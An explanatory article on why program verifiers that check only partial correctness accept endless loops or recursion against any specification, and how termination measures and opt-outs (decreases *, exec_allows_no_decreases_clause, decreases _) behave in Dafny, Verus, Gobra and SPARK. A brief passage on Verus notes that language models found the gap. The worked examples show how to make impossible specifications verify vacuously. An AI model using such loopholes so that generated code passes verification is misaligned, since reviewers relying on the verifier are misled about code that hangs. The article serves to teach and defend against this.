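# Non-termination as a loophole in verified code

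## Why does a program that never returns satisfy any specification?

A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, for every possible input. It usually does this by passing logical formulas to an automated theorem prover. Such a proof is stronger than testing, which covers only some inputs, but many verifiers prove only that the program's result is correct if the program returns. A program that runs forever never returns a result, so it can't return a wrong one. These verifiers will therefore accept it against any specification, even one that no terminating program could meet.

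This usually matters little when people write software they intend to use, because a program that hangs is useless and its author soon notices. It matters more when people check only the verifier's result, as can happen when a language model writes the code. Verifiers accept programs that never return because the rules of program proof allow it, not because the verifiers have a bug.

### What a program proof consists of

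A routine's specification consists of a precondition, which must hold when the routine is called, and a postcondition, which must hold when it returns. A routine for whole-number square roots might have the precondition x ≥ 0 and the postcondition r² ≤ x < (r + 1)², where r is the result. To prove that code without loops meets its specification, one steps through the text and works out what each statement does to the variables. Loops are harder because the text doesn't show how many times they will run.

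The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. The University of Washington's *Practice*, a page of course notes from 2026, gives a very small example. The loop is `while x < n do x := x + 1`, the precondition is x ≤ n, and the claim is that x = n at the end. The invariant is x ≤ n. It holds at the start by the precondition. Each pass preserves it, because a pass only happens when x < n, and then x + 1 ≤ n. The loop exits only when x < n is false, and x ≤ n still holds then, so x = n. The same three checks work however many passes the loop makes.

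If the loop body is instead `x := x`, which does nothing, the same proof still works. The invariant holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and x = n follows on exit. But whenever x starts below n, the loop never ends. None of the three checks establishes that the loop exits, and the third establishes only that x = n if it does.

The usual notation for such claims is the Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}, where P is the precondition, S the program and Q the postcondition. It means that if S starts in a state satisfying P, and if S returns, then Q holds at that point. This guarantee is partial correctness. Total correctness is partial correctness together with a guarantee that S does return. The rule for loops is the argument just given with the particulars removed. Writing I for the invariant and C for the loop's condition (its guard):

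from {I and C} S {I}, conclude {I} while C do S {I and not C}.

The inventors of the method saw the gap from the beginning. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces the text of a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing asked programmers to supply assertions that a checker could verify one by one and, separately, a quantity that decreases until the machine stops. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached assertions to the arrows of a flowchart and warned that they offer "no security against nonterminating loops". Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, moved the method from flowcharts to program text. He acknowledged that the rules give no basis for proving termination, so a triple should be read as holding "provided that the program successfully terminates". Edsger Dijkstra then made termination part of the definition itself,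 in a 1974 manuscript that appeared in a journal in 1975. Apt and Olderog (2019) give a longer history in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*.

Hoare's own worked example shows how easy the gap is to miss. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do  r := r - y;  q := 1 + q
```

All variables are nonnegative integers, there is no precondition, and the postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y·q, so that q is the quotient and r the remainder. The formal proof takes twelve lines. But let y be 0. Then the guard 0 ≤ r always holds, each subtraction leaves r as it was, and the loop never ends. The postcondition would require r < 0, which no nonnegative integer satisfies. So for this one input the proof that introduced the notation establishes an impossible result, and it does so without any error, because the guarantee is vacuous: it holds only because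 the case it speaks of, the program's return, never occurs. (Hoare did call the property a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.)

### Two kinds of weakest precondition

Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and a calculus for the derivation of programs* reformulated the triple in terms of starting states. It introduced the weakest precondition wp(S, Q), which describes all the starting states from which S is certain to return in a state satisfying Q. "Weakest" here means most permissive. Dijkstra's first law for it, the "Law of the Excluded Miracle", is wp(S, false) = false. Since no state satisfies "false", no starting state can guarantee that a program will return in one.

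Partial correctness has an operator of its own, the weakest liberal precondition wlp(S, Q), which describes all the starting states from which S either ends in a state satisfying Q or never ends. For deterministic programs, which the rest of this section assumes, the two are related by

wp(S, Q) = wp(S, true) and wlp(S, Q),

because wp(S, true) is simply the condition that S returns. On code without loops or recursion they agree. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, a thesis chapter from RWTH Aachen University, contains a loop on which they come apart: `while x ≠ 0 do x := x - 1`, with the postcondition x = 0. Under wp the answer is that x must start as a natural number. Under wlp the answer is "true", meaning any start will do, including x = −1, from which the program counts downwards forever.

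The same chapter has the calculation for the endless loop, and it is worth following because it locates the difference exactly. Let X be the condition we are after for `while C do S` with postcondition Q. Either the loop exits at once, in which case Q must hold already, or it runs the body once and finds itself at the start of the same loop, in which case X must hold again. So X has to satisfy the equation

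X = (not C and Q) or (C and the precondition of S for X).

If C is "true" and S is empty, the equation reduces to X = X, which every condition satisfies. For total correctness, the right solution is the smallest. It is built by starting with no states and adding those from which the loop exits with Q true within one pass, two passes and so on. Since `while true` never exits, no states are added, and the answer is false whatever Q is. For partial correctness, the right solution is the largest. It is found by starting with all states and removing those from which the loop exits with Q false. For `while true` no states are removed, so the answer is true, again for any Q.

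Teaching material often uses "weakest precondition" to mean the weakest liberal precondition. Slides from Purdue University give True as the weakest precondition of a `while true` loop, and the Washington notes define wp through partial-correctness triples. A tool's documentation may do the same, so the label wp alone doesn't show that anyone has proved termination.

### A proper factor of 7

Suppose a routine has no precondition and must return a whole number strictly between 1 and 7 that divides 7, but no such number exists.

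```
routine ProperFactorOfSeven() returns d
  ensures 1 < d and d < 7 and 7 mod d = 0
{
  while true
    invariant true
  { }
}
```

The word `ensures` introduces the postcondition. No return value can satisfy it, because 7 is prime. The only candidates for d are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and dividing 7 by them leaves remainders of 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1.

The proof under partial correctness has three steps. First, an empty body changes nothing, so it preserves any invariant, including the trivial invariant "true". Second, the loop rule gives {true} while true do nothing {true and not true}, and "true and not true" is false. Third, a postcondition can be replaced by anything it implies, and false implies everything, including that d is a proper factor of 7, so the routine meets its specification. The proof uses no facts about 7 or about factors, so the same steps would also prove that d is an even prime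 larger than 10. The triple with precondition true, body `while true` and postcondition false is a standard classroom exercise, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Hoare Logic, Part I* includes it in a list of practice triples.

A function that never returns can also make false assertions in its callers pass verification. Gobra's *Termination*, a chapter of the tutorial for a verifier of Go programs, has a function `infiniteZero` with the postcondition `false`. Its body is an endless loop followed by `return 0`. The main program calls it, stores the result in `r`, and asserts that `r` equals 1. Gobra accepts both pieces, although the only return statement returns 0, because by default it checks only partial correctness. According to the tutorial, this is acceptable in the sense that a running program never reaches the assertion. That is a decent defence of partial correctness, since the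 user never gets a wrong result. But the user gets no result at all, and the verifier gives no warning of this.

### What the verifier does with a loop

Verifiers such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, don't search for proofs in Hoare's logic directly. They translate the program into a small intermediate language without loops and compute formulas from the translation. Three of its statements matter here. `assert A` obliges the verifier to prove A at that point. `assume A` lets it take A for granted from there on. `havoc x` gives x an arbitrary unknown value, which amounts to forgetting whatever the verifier had established about x. The Washington notes give the translation of `while C do S` with invariant I:

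```
assert I
havoc (every variable the loop changes)
assume I
if C then
    S
    assert I
    assume false
else
    (carry on with the code after the loop)
```

The first line checks that the invariant holds on entry. The next two put the program in an arbitrary pass through the loop, where the verifier can assume only the invariant. If the guard holds there, the body runs once, and the second `assert` checks that the invariant still holds. The `assume false` that follows ends the analysis of that branch, because anything can be proved from false. This line appears in the translation of every loop and does no harm, because the pass just checked was arbitrary and the next one therefore needs no separate check.

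The loop exits through the else branch, where the guard is false, so the verifier can now use both the invariant and the negated guard. Slides from the University of Washington show this as an explicit statement, `assume ¬Guard`, placed right after the loop.

With the guard "true", that statement becomes `assume not true`, which is equivalent to `assume false`, so both branches now end the same way. To establish Q after `assume A`, the verifier must prove only "A implies Q". After the loop it must therefore prove "false implies that d is a proper factor of 7", which is true because false implies anything. The verifier would also accept an assertion that 1 = 2 at the same point. No obligation fails, so it reports no errors.

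Lecture slides from Imperial College London explain `assume e` as equivalent to `while (!e) { }`, a loop that spins for as long as e is false. Execution gets past the loop only if e holds, so e is true wherever the program continues. Substituting false for e gives `while (true) { }`, so for partial correctness, an endless loop in the source code is equivalent to an `assume false` in the translation. In 2008 a user of Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, found the hypothesis true = false among the facts available after an endless loop, and asked on the mailing list whether people who forgot to prove termination might be able to prove any postcondition.

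The guard need not be the literal word "true" either. All it takes is an invariant that rules out leaving the loop. Consider an apparently sincere attempt at the factor routine:

```
d := 2
while not (d < 7 and 7 mod d = 0)
  invariant d ≥ 2
{ d := d + 1 }
```

The loop tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a proper factor. After the loop, the verifier assumes d ≥ 2 and the negated guard, which together are exactly the postcondition, so the proof is immediate. The same proof works for any property that a program can test, because a loop that searches until it finds a value with that property is partially correct whether or not such a value exists. If there is none and integers have unlimited size, the loop counts upwards forever, though nothing in the code looks like a trick.

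### Routines that call themselves

Recursion gives a second route to the same place, and a shorter one.

```
routine ProperFactorOfSeven() returns d
  ensures 1 < d and d < 7 and 7 mod d = 0
{
  d := ProperFactorOfSeven()
}
```

A verifier handles a call using only the called routine's specification, not its body. It proves that the precondition holds, discards the old value of d, and assumes the postcondition for the new one. This makes it feasible to verify large programs, since each routine can be checked separately against the specifications of the others. But here the routine calls itself, so after the call the verifier assumes that d is a proper factor of 7, which is what it has to prove.

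This reasoning is sound for partial correctness, even though it looks circular. Rules for recursive procedures go back to a second paper of Hoare's, from 1971, as Apt and Olderog recount. If a call returns, only finitely many calls took place inside it, so one can argue from the innermost call outwards. The innermost call returned without calling itself, so its result is correct without the assumption. The call around it relied on a correct result, so its result is correct too, and so on up to the original call. The routine above has no innermost call, so the argument has no starting point, but it doesn't need one because no call ever returns. On a real machine, the program would eventually run out of memory for pending calls and crash, which the proof doesn't cover.

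Assuming a routine's own postcondition when verifying its recursive calls is often legitimate and sometimes unavoidable, so a verifier can't just forbid it. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) uses McCarthy's 91 function as an example. Given n above 100, the function returns n − 10. Otherwise it calls itself on n + 11, names the result tmp, and calls itself again on tmp. The claim is that the answer is 91 for every n up to 100. The proof has to use the postcondition for the inner call, because the value of tmp is otherwise unknown. Unlike the proof of the fake factor routine, this one must also show that 111 − n gets smaller at each recursive call and never drops below zero. The first call meets this requirement because n + 11 is larger than n and at most 111. For the second, the postcondition gives tmp = 91 when n ≤ 89 and tmp = n + 1 when n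 is between 90 and 100. In both cases tmp is larger than n and at most 101, so the requirement is met again.

We could add such a quantity to the factor routine, for example by giving it a parameter k and having it call itself on k − 1. Since k can't fall forever, the routine must now return without a further call in some case, perhaps k = 0. In that case it has to produce a proper factor of 7 without the help of a recursive call, and the proof fails there.

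### Why ghost code must always terminate

So far the falsehoods have stayed behind code that never finishes. In one place that protection disappears. Verified programs usually contain ghost code, which serves only the proof and which the compiler removes before the program runs. The typical case is a lemma, a ghost routine whose postcondition is a mathematical fact and whose body is the proof of it. A caller that needs the fact calls the lemma, and the verifier treats the call like any other, assuming the postcondition afterwards. Suppose a verifier applied only partial correctness to lemmas:

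```
lemma Anything()
  ensures false
{
  Anything()
}

routine ProperFactorOfSeven() returns d
  ensures 1 < d and d < 7 and 7 mod d = 0
{
  Anything()
  d := 3
}
```

The lemma `Anything` verifies for the reason given in the previous section. After the routine calls it, the verifier assumes false, and the routine's postcondition follows. The compiler then removes the call because it is ghost code. The compiled routine sets d to 3 and returns at once, with a proof that 3 divides 7.

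Partial correctness means that if a routine returns, its result is right. The endless loop in executable code satisfied this vacuously because the routine never returned. Here the routine returns a wrong result, so even partial correctness fails. In executable code, non-termination stops the program from reaching the point where the false conclusion would apply. When the lemma is erased, the program can reach that point, but the proof still relies on the false conclusion. A ghost loop with guard "true" would cause the same problem.

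Recursive functions in ghost code can cause problems even if nothing calls them. A verifier treats the definition of a mathematical function as an equation. A definition such as f(n) = f(n) + 1 would run forever as a program, but as an equation it reduces to 0 = 1 after subtracting f(n) from both sides.

A verifier can therefore make termination optional for executable code but must require it for ghost code. Dafny makes this distinction, as its tutorial page *Termination* shows. Dafny proves termination everywhere by default. It has an opt-out for programs that should run forever, such as stream processors, but loops can use it only if they are not ghost.

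### Termination measures

A termination measure, the kind of quantity that appeared in the 91 function, closes the gap. It is a value that gets smaller at each loop pass or recursive call and cannot get smaller forever. The programmer states it in an annotation called the decreases clause. For the loop `while x < n do x := x + 1`, the measure is n − x. Floyd's 1967 version was already fully general. The values come from a well-ordered set, where no sequence can decrease forever, and one shows that each step of the program decreases the value. As Floyd pointed out, the method is attractive because it proves a fact about the whole run by looking at one step at a time, as invariants do.

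In the translation of a loop this costs two lines. CBMC, a checker for C programs, adds the comparison at the end of the arbitrary pass, next to the second check of the invariant, and the verified generator of proof obligations that Nezamabadi and colleagues built for Dafny does likewise. Writing m for the measure, the first branch becomes:

```
if C then
    old := m
    S
    assert I
    assert 0 ≤ old and m < old
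    assume false
```

The new assertion comes before `assume false`, so the verifier has to prove it. It can't do this for `while true { }`, because an empty body changes no variable, so m equals old whatever expression the programmer chooses. The proof also fails for the seemingly genuine search for a factor. The expression 7 − d gets smaller on every pass, but the loop is still running when d reaches 8 and the expression equals −1, which violates the lower bound.

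The exact form of that bound varies. Nezamabadi and colleagues require the measure to be nonnegative both before and after the pass. Dafny is slightly laxer and allows the measure to become negative if the loop then stops. In the tutorial's example, i increases from 0 in steps of 5 while i < 11, so the measure 11 − i takes the values 11, 6, 1 and then −4, when the loop stops.

Sometimes a single number isn't enough, and the programmer gives a list of numbers in order of priority. These lists are compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. For pairs, *Hoare Logic* (Maderbacher, 2023) defines (a, b) < (c, d) to hold when a < c, or when a = c and b < d. The second component can increase by any amount when the first decreases. If the components are natural numbers, the pair still can't keep decreasing forever, because the first can decrease only finitely many times, and while the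 first stays the same, so can the second.

The standard illustration is the Ackermann function, which the Dafny tutorial defines like this:

```
Ack(m, n) = n + 1                        if m = 0
            Ack(m - 1, 1)                if m > 0 and n = 0
            Ack(m - 1, Ack(m, n - 1))    otherwise
```

The measure is the pair (m, n). In the second line m falls, so it doesn't matter that n rises from 0 to 1. In the third line, the inner call keeps m the same and lowers n. The outer call lowers m, so its second argument can be anything. That argument may be enormous, and the termination proof doesn't show how large it is.

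Turing also used a decreasing quantity to show termination in 1949. For a factorial program with two nested loops, he proposed the ordinal (n − r)ω² + (r − s)ω + k, which Leroy identifies with the lexicographic order on the triple (n − r, r − s, k). The first component counts down the outer loop, the second counts down the inner loop, and k marks the machine's position in the flowchart. For readers who disliked ordinals, Turing offered the integer 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k. Its multipliers are large enough that a fall in an earlier component outweighs any rise in a later one.

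Dafny guesses easy termination measures, such as B − A for a loop guard of the form A < B. A person or a model has to find the others, and no procedure can decide whether every program terminates.

### A binary search that never ends

The factor routine is a toy, in that nobody would write it by mistake. The Gobra tutorial has a case that somebody might. Binary search looks for a target in a sorted array by keeping two markers, low and high, and repeatedly halving the stretch between them:

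```
low := 0;  high := length of arr
while low < high
{
  mid := (low + high) / 2        (rounded down)
  if arr[mid] < target
    then low := mid              (should be mid + 1)
    else high := mid
}
```

The routine returns low and a flag indicating whether the target is at that position. The postcondition is that every element before that position is smaller than the target and every element from there on is at least as large. One example is a search for 8 in the array 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, with positions numbered from 0.

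| Pass | low | high | high − low | mid | arr[mid] | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | low becomes 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | low becomes 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 8 | high becomes 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | low becomes 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | low becomes 5 |

Nothing changes from the fourth pass on, because the midpoint of 5 and 6 rounds down to 5, and the faulty line sets low to 5, the value it already had.

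Without a decreases clause, Gobra accepts this code. The invariant is that low never exceeds high, both stay within the array, any element just before low is smaller than the target, and any element at high is not. The invariant still holds when the bug sets low to mid, because the element at mid is smaller than the target and, since the array is sorted, so is any element before it. On exit low equals high, and the postcondition follows, so any answer the routine returns is correct.

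The faulty search returns only if the array is empty or the target is no larger than its first element. Otherwise, the element at low starts out smaller than the target and stays so, because low only moves to positions whose elements are smaller than the target. The marker high only moves to positions whose elements are not smaller, so the two markers never meet, and the loop exits only when they do. On the array above, the search answers correctly for 0 and for negative numbers and hangs on every other target. A verifier that checks only partial correctness accepts the program.

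Using high − low as the measure exposes the error. In the branch that sets high to mid, the measure falls because mid is always below high. The faulty branch sets low to mid, so the new value is high − mid, which is smaller than high − low only if mid is larger than low. When the markers are one apart, mid equals low, so Gobra can't prove that the measure decreases and reports that the function might not terminate. With `low := mid + 1`, the new value is high − mid − 1, which is always smaller than high − low, and the proof succeeds.

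Neither high nor the length of the array minus low works alone as a measure for the repaired loop, because each stays the same when the other changes. The lexicographic pair (high, length minus low) does work, because on every pass either high falls, or it stays the same and low rises. The pair also rules out the faulty version, since neither component changes on the fourth pass.

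## How can termination checking be missing or switched off in program verifiers?

Gobra accepted the faulty binary search because nobody had requested a termination proof. Other verifiers require the proof unless the programmer opts out. Someone reviewing code written by a colleague or a language model needs to know both the default and where an opt-out has to appear. In Dafny, it usually appears in the signature (the name, parameters and specification that callers rely on) of every routine that depends on the unproved code. In Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, the opt-out can appear on one helper function or once at the top of the whole program, and nothing in the functions that call the helper shows that it was used.

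### Dafny's default

Dafny proves termination for loops and recursion, even in a program that contains no decreases clauses. If a recursive routine has no clause, Dafny guesses that its parameters get smaller at each call. The guess is right for most recursive functions, such as a factorial function that calls itself on n − 1. If the guess is wrong, verification fails until the programmer supplies a measure that works.

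Supplying a termination measure can take effort. Dafny's reference manual opens with a competition problem in which a method walks along a linked list looking for the first 0. If the list had no 0 and its last node linked back to an earlier one, the walk would never end. The solution gives each node a ghost field that holds the sequence of elements from that node onwards. Sequences in Dafny are finite, so the length of the full sequence minus the number of nodes already passed is a termination measure. The compiled program never uses the field, which the programmer added to specify what the method returns and to prove that it stops.

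For recursion, Dafny compares the caller's measure with the measure of the routine it calls. Both are lists of values in lexicographic order, and the values needn't be numbers. The manual defines an order for every type, in which `false` is smaller than `true` and a set is smaller than any larger set that contains it. Dafny also adds entries of its own to each list. At the end it puts a fictitious value, written ⊤, that is larger than anything a program can compute. At the front it puts two ranks:

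- The first is the rank of the module, a named group of declarations such as a library. A module ranks above every module it imports.
- The second is the method's rank within its module. A method ranks above the methods it calls, except that methods which call each other share a rank.

For an ordinary call to some other method, one of the two ranks falls and Dafny needs nothing further. The rest of the list matters only for recursion, as in this pair, adapted from the manual:

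```
method NextRow(rows: nat)
{
  var cells: nat := *;      // any natural number
  NextCell(rows, cells);
}

method NextCell(rows: nat, cells: nat)
{
  if cells > 0 { NextCell(rows, cells - 1); }
  else if rows > 0 { NextRow(rows - 1); }
}
```

The two methods call each other, so they share both ranks and the comparison starts with the parameters. The measure of `NextRow` is (rows, ⊤) and that of `NextCell` is (rows, cells, ⊤). When `NextRow` calls `NextCell`, `rows` stays the same and any value of `cells` is smaller than ⊤. When `NextCell` calls itself, `cells` falls, and when it calls `NextRow`, `rows` falls. The measure therefore falls with every call, so Dafny accepts both methods without a `decreases` clause.

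### Opting out with `decreases *`

A programmer who wants a loop or method to run forever, or who can't find a measure, can write `decreases *` instead of a measure. Dafny then skips the termination proof for that loop or method. The manual allows this on loops and on compiled methods, which consist of executable statements. It forbids it on lemmas and other ghost methods, which must always terminate, and on functions, which in Dafny are mathematical expressions without side effects. The ban includes compiled functions, presumably because proofs can use their definitions as equations too.

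One further rule decides what a reviewer gets to see. A method that contains a loop marked `decreases *`, or that calls a method marked `decreases *`, must carry the mark itself. Here is the search for a proper factor of 7 again, now in Dafny and with two callers above it:

```
method ProperFactorOfSeven() returns (d: int)
  ensures 1 < d < 7 && 7 % d == 0
  decreases *
{
  d := 2;
  while !(d < 7 && 7 % d == 0)
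    invariant d >= 2
    decreases *
  { d := d + 1; }
}

method ChooseBlockSize() returns (size: int)
  ensures 1 < size < 7
  decreases *
{
  size := ProperFactorOfSeven();
}

method Main()
  decreases *
{
  var size := ChooseBlockSize();
  print size;
}
```

The only endless loop is in the first method, `ProperFactorOfSeven`. The loop's `decreases *` requires another on the method's signature, which requires one on `ChooseBlockSize`, which requires one on `Main`. If the programmer deletes any of the four, Dafny rejects the program. `ChooseBlockSize` would otherwise look harmless, since its body is a single call and some number between 1 and 7 obviously exists. But the reviewer can see from the `decreases *` just before its body that nobody has proved that it returns.

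The rule also means that if `Main` has no `decreases *`, no method it calls, directly or indirectly, has one either. A reviewer can rule out this kind of non-termination for a whole program by reading the signature of `Main`. If the person who commissions the code fixes the signatures in advance and leaves out `decreases *`, the programmer can't use it in those methods or in anything they call.

A `decreases *` mark doesn't show why it was needed, though. A server that should run until someone shuts it down has the same mark as the search for a factor of 7, and so does a method that always stops but whose author couldn't prove it. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer has to follow the marks down to the loop or recursive call they come from.

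### Calls that Dafny doesn't follow

Traits are an exception to the rule about reading one signature. A trait is a list of methods that several classes can each implement in their own way. A call made through a trait runs the object's own implementation, which is selected only when the program runs (dynamic dispatch), so the verifier can't always determine which body a call will reach.

Dafny's help page on the subject has an example in which this matters. With more descriptive names, it looks like this:

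```
module Library {
  trait {:termination false} Task {
    method run()
  }
  class Starter {
    static method start(t: Task) { t.run(); }
  }
}

module Client {
  import opened Library
  class Endless extends Task {
    method run() { Starter.start(this); }
  }
}
```

Suppose a program calls `run` on an object of the class `Endless`. `run` passes the object to `start`, which calls `run` on it again, and so on forever. The code contains no loop, neither method calls itself directly, and `decreases *` appears nowhere.

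Dafny accepts the cycle because of the ranks it puts at the front of each measure. `Endless.run` is in `Client`, which imports `Library` and so ranks above it. The measure therefore falls when `Endless.run` calls `start` in `Library`. When `start` calls `run`, Dafny checks the call against the trait's declaration of `run`. That declaration is in the same module as `start` and has no body, so it calls nothing and ranks below `start`, and the measure falls again. Both comparisons are correct for the methods as declared, but the second call actually runs `Endless.run`, which ranks above `start`.

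Normally Dafny prevents this by refusing to let a class extend a trait from another module. According to the help page, decreases clauses are older than traits in Dafny, and the designers added this "draconian restriction" to keep proofs sound when they introduced dynamic dispatch. It also rules out a reasonable design in which a library provides a trait and its users write the classes. Two attributes lift the restriction. The library's author can write `{:termination false}` on the trait, as above, or the user can write `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination` on the class. Either way, the programmer must then make sure that no such cycle exists.

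The Dafny page recommends putting the attribute on the class, so that library users have to opt in to what the page calls an unsoundness. If the library's author puts the attribute on the trait instead, a user can write `Endless` without seeing a warning.

The methods in the example have no postconditions, but the argument would also work if they did. If the trait's `run` and `start` both had the postcondition `false`, the proof of each could take it from the call to the other, just as the recursive factor routine took its postcondition from its call to itself. A similar cycle among lemmas would be worse, because the program could then return a wrong result. To rule out endless calls, a reviewer of Dafny code has to search the program and its libraries for these two attributes as well as read the top signature.

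### Verus before and after the change

Verus has three kinds of function. Specification functions define mathematical notions, proof functions are lemmas, and executable functions are ordinary Rust code. The first two are ghost code. *Verus* (2023), a paper on the tool's design, summarizes the rules for each kind in a table. Specification and proof functions must terminate, but the entry for executable functions reads "nontermination ok". Under that rule, an executable loop needed no termination measure, and a loop that never ended would satisfy any postcondition, a gap that language models later found.

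This was acceptable because, as the same table shows, executable functions may call proof functions, but neither kind of ghost function may call an executable one. An endless executable function therefore can't supply a lemma with a false conclusion, and at worst it hangs. Verus was sound for partial correctness, which was all it guaranteed for executable code.

Verus does not exempt ghost functions from its termination check. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* gives the example of a function called `bogus`, which the tool rejects because bogus(i) is defined as bogus(i) + 1. But some useful definitions make sense only for certain inputs. A function that counts down to zero works for natural numbers but would go on forever from −1. Verus' *decreases … when … via …* describes how the programmer can add a condition such as `when n >= 0`, which Verus assumes while proving that the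 measure decreases. The definition then holds only where the condition does, and the function's value for other inputs is unknown. Writing `when false` after `bogus` would remove the need to prove anything about its measure, but it would also remove the equation that made the function dangerous. The assumption is therefore harmless, unlike a simple exemption from the check, which would keep that equation.

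Verus stopped exempting executable loops from termination checking in 2025. *KVerus* (2026), a paper about a system that uses language models to write Verus proofs, identifies release 20250813 (13 August 2025) as the one that introduced "a breaking requirement for explicit decreases clauses". That date comes from users of Verus, not from its release notes, and the paper reports tests of only three releases. The previous release tested was from 30 June, so it's safe to conclude that the requirement was in force by mid-August, but it could have arrived in a release some weeks earlier.

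The paper also measured how two proof-writing systems handled the changes in Verus. Both used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.0 on the same 313 single-file tasks. AutoVerus, the older system, relies on fixed examples in its prompts. KVerus looks up documentation that matches the release in use.

| Verus release | Tasks KVerus solved | Tasks AutoVerus solved |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | 254 | 234 |
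| 30 June 2025 | 217 | 187 |
| 13 August 2025 | 251 | 178 |

*KVerus* reports that AutoVerus lost 23.9% of its successes between the first release and the last. Decreases clauses don't explain all of this loss, because AutoVerus had already lost 47 of the 56 tasks by the June release, which the paper attributes to an unspecified change in the toolchain. If the new requirement did arrive in August, it accounts for a net loss of at most nine tasks. That is fewer than one might expect from a rule that affects every executable loop, which suggests that the model either was already writing decreases clauses unprompted or could add them once it saw the error message.

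Existing proofs also needed repair, and *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) includes a prompt for using a language model to convert proofs from an older version of Verus to a newer one. The prompt instructs the model to add a decreases clause to every loop and recursive function that lacks one, and otherwise to leave the specification unchanged. For a loop that increases i at each pass, it suggests n − i. It also lists the new error messages the model may encounter, "loop must have a decreases clause" and the equivalent for recursive functions.

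### Why Verus calls its check a lint

Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* says that Verus currently requires a decreases clause on loops and recursion in executable functions by default, even though it still allows these functions not to terminate. The check establishes that a function terminates, assuming that every function it calls also terminates. The guide therefore tells readers to treat it as "a lint, not a complete guarantee of termination", meaning a check that catches common mistakes but may miss some.

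The attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` switches the requirement off. With it, two functions are enough to show what the assumption lets through:

```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn helper() -> (d: u64)
    ensures
        1 < d < 7,
        7 % d == 0,
{
    loop { }
}

fn caller() -> (d: u64)
    ensures
        1 < d < 7,
        7 % d == 0,
{
    let mut i: u64 = 0;
    while i < 3
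        invariant i <= 3,
        decreases 3 - i,
    {
        i = i + 1;
    }
    helper()
}
```

The helper satisfies its impossible postcondition because it never returns, and the attribute exempts its loop from needing a measure. The caller has no such attribute, so Verus checks its loop. The loop passes because its measure, 3 − i, decreases from 3 to 0 over three iterations. For the call on the last line, Verus uses the helper's postcondition, which is what the caller must prove, without checking whether the helper terminates. So `caller` verifies, but when it runs, it completes its three iterations, calls the helper and hangs.

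The equivalent program in Dafny would need `decreases *` on the helper and therefore on the caller. In Verus the reviewer has to find the attribute, which may be far from the function it affects. Verus' *Attributes* explains that it can apply to a function, a module or a crate (a whole Rust package) and that it affects everything inside. One line at the top of a crate restores the old rule for every loop in it without changing the text of any function.

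Programmers have less freedom to skip the termination check for recursion. Verus treats functions that call each other, directly or through other functions, as recursive, so they are also checked. Each needs a `decreases` clause, and the measure must decrease on every call between them. The assumption therefore applies to calls that leave such a group, like the call from `caller` to `helper`.

The gap would therefore close if nobody used an exemption. In a crate where every executable function passes the check, functions that call nothing terminate. Functions that call only those also terminate, because the assumption about their callees is then true, and the same argument applies to their callers in turn. The argument fails if a function depends, directly or indirectly, on an exempted function or on code that Verus never examined. The attribute `external_body`, for example, makes Verus trust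 a function's specification without checking its body, which might contain an endless loop or, worse, return a wrong answer. So the lint can support a conclusion about the whole program, but a person has to do the tracking that Dafny does through its signatures.

A related attribute, `assume_termination`, currently does very little. Verus describes it as assuming that an executable function terminates even though it has no decreases clause, and adds that this is "currently unneeded" because the termination check already assumes that callees terminate. The attribute would matter if Verus began to track whether they do. Calling a function that is merely exempt from the check would then presumably make the caller's termination proof fail, since the function might not return. Marking the function `assume_termination` would avoid this by having Verus assume, without proof, that it returns.

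### Assuming termination in Gobra

Gobra already has an annotation of that second kind. Gobra proves only partial correctness for a function without a `decreases` clause, as it did for the binary search. Writing `decreases` requests a termination proof, and for simple functions Gobra can infer the measure. Writing `decreases _` makes Gobra assume that the function terminates.

The tutorial demonstrates the danger with a Fibonacci function, `buggynacci`, that mistakenly calls itself on n − 0 instead of n − 1, so for any n above 1 it repeats the same call forever. With `decreases n`, Gobra reports that the function might not terminate. With `decreases _`, Gobra accepts it, along with a second function, `client`, which calls `buggynacci` and then `doSomethingVeryImportant`. The specification of `client` has an ordinary `decreases`, so Gobra has apparently proved that `client` terminates, but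 in practice the program never reaches `doSomethingVeryImportant`.

Dafny's asterisk and Gobra's underscore have opposite effects on callers. The asterisk means that the method may run forever, so Dafny rejects any caller declared to terminate. The underscore tells Gobra to assume that the function terminates, and callers' termination proofs can rely on that assumption. A reviewer who sees `decreases` on `client` therefore can't tell whether its termination is fully proved or depends on an assumption several calls below. The tutorial gives two legitimate uses for the underscore. It can mark a function whose termination somebody has proved with another tool, or one whose proof has to wait while people verify a large codebase gradually.

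### SPARK, Frama-C and CBMC

GNATprove is the verifier for SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. AdaCore's documentation page *Subprogram Contracts* lists four outcomes that the guarantee for a verified routine allows. The routine may return in a state that satisfies its postcondition, raise an exception that its contract allows, stop because it ran out of memory, or not terminate at all, "when it is allowed by its termination contract".

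That contract is part of the routine's specification. Adding `Always_Terminates` to a procedure requires it to terminate, possibly only under a stated condition, and `Subprogram_Variant` supplies the measure for recursive routines. Sourceware's *Pragma Loop_Variant* describes a separate annotation for loops, which accepts increasing as well as decreasing quantities. The expressions must have discrete types, which in Ada have a largest as well as a smallest value, so a quantity cannot increase forever either.

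SPARK can also require the reverse. If a procedure is marked `No_Return`, GNATprove checks that it never returns, so it must raise an exception, call another routine that doesn't return, or loop forever. An endless loop is correct behaviour for such a procedure, and callers can see this from its signature.

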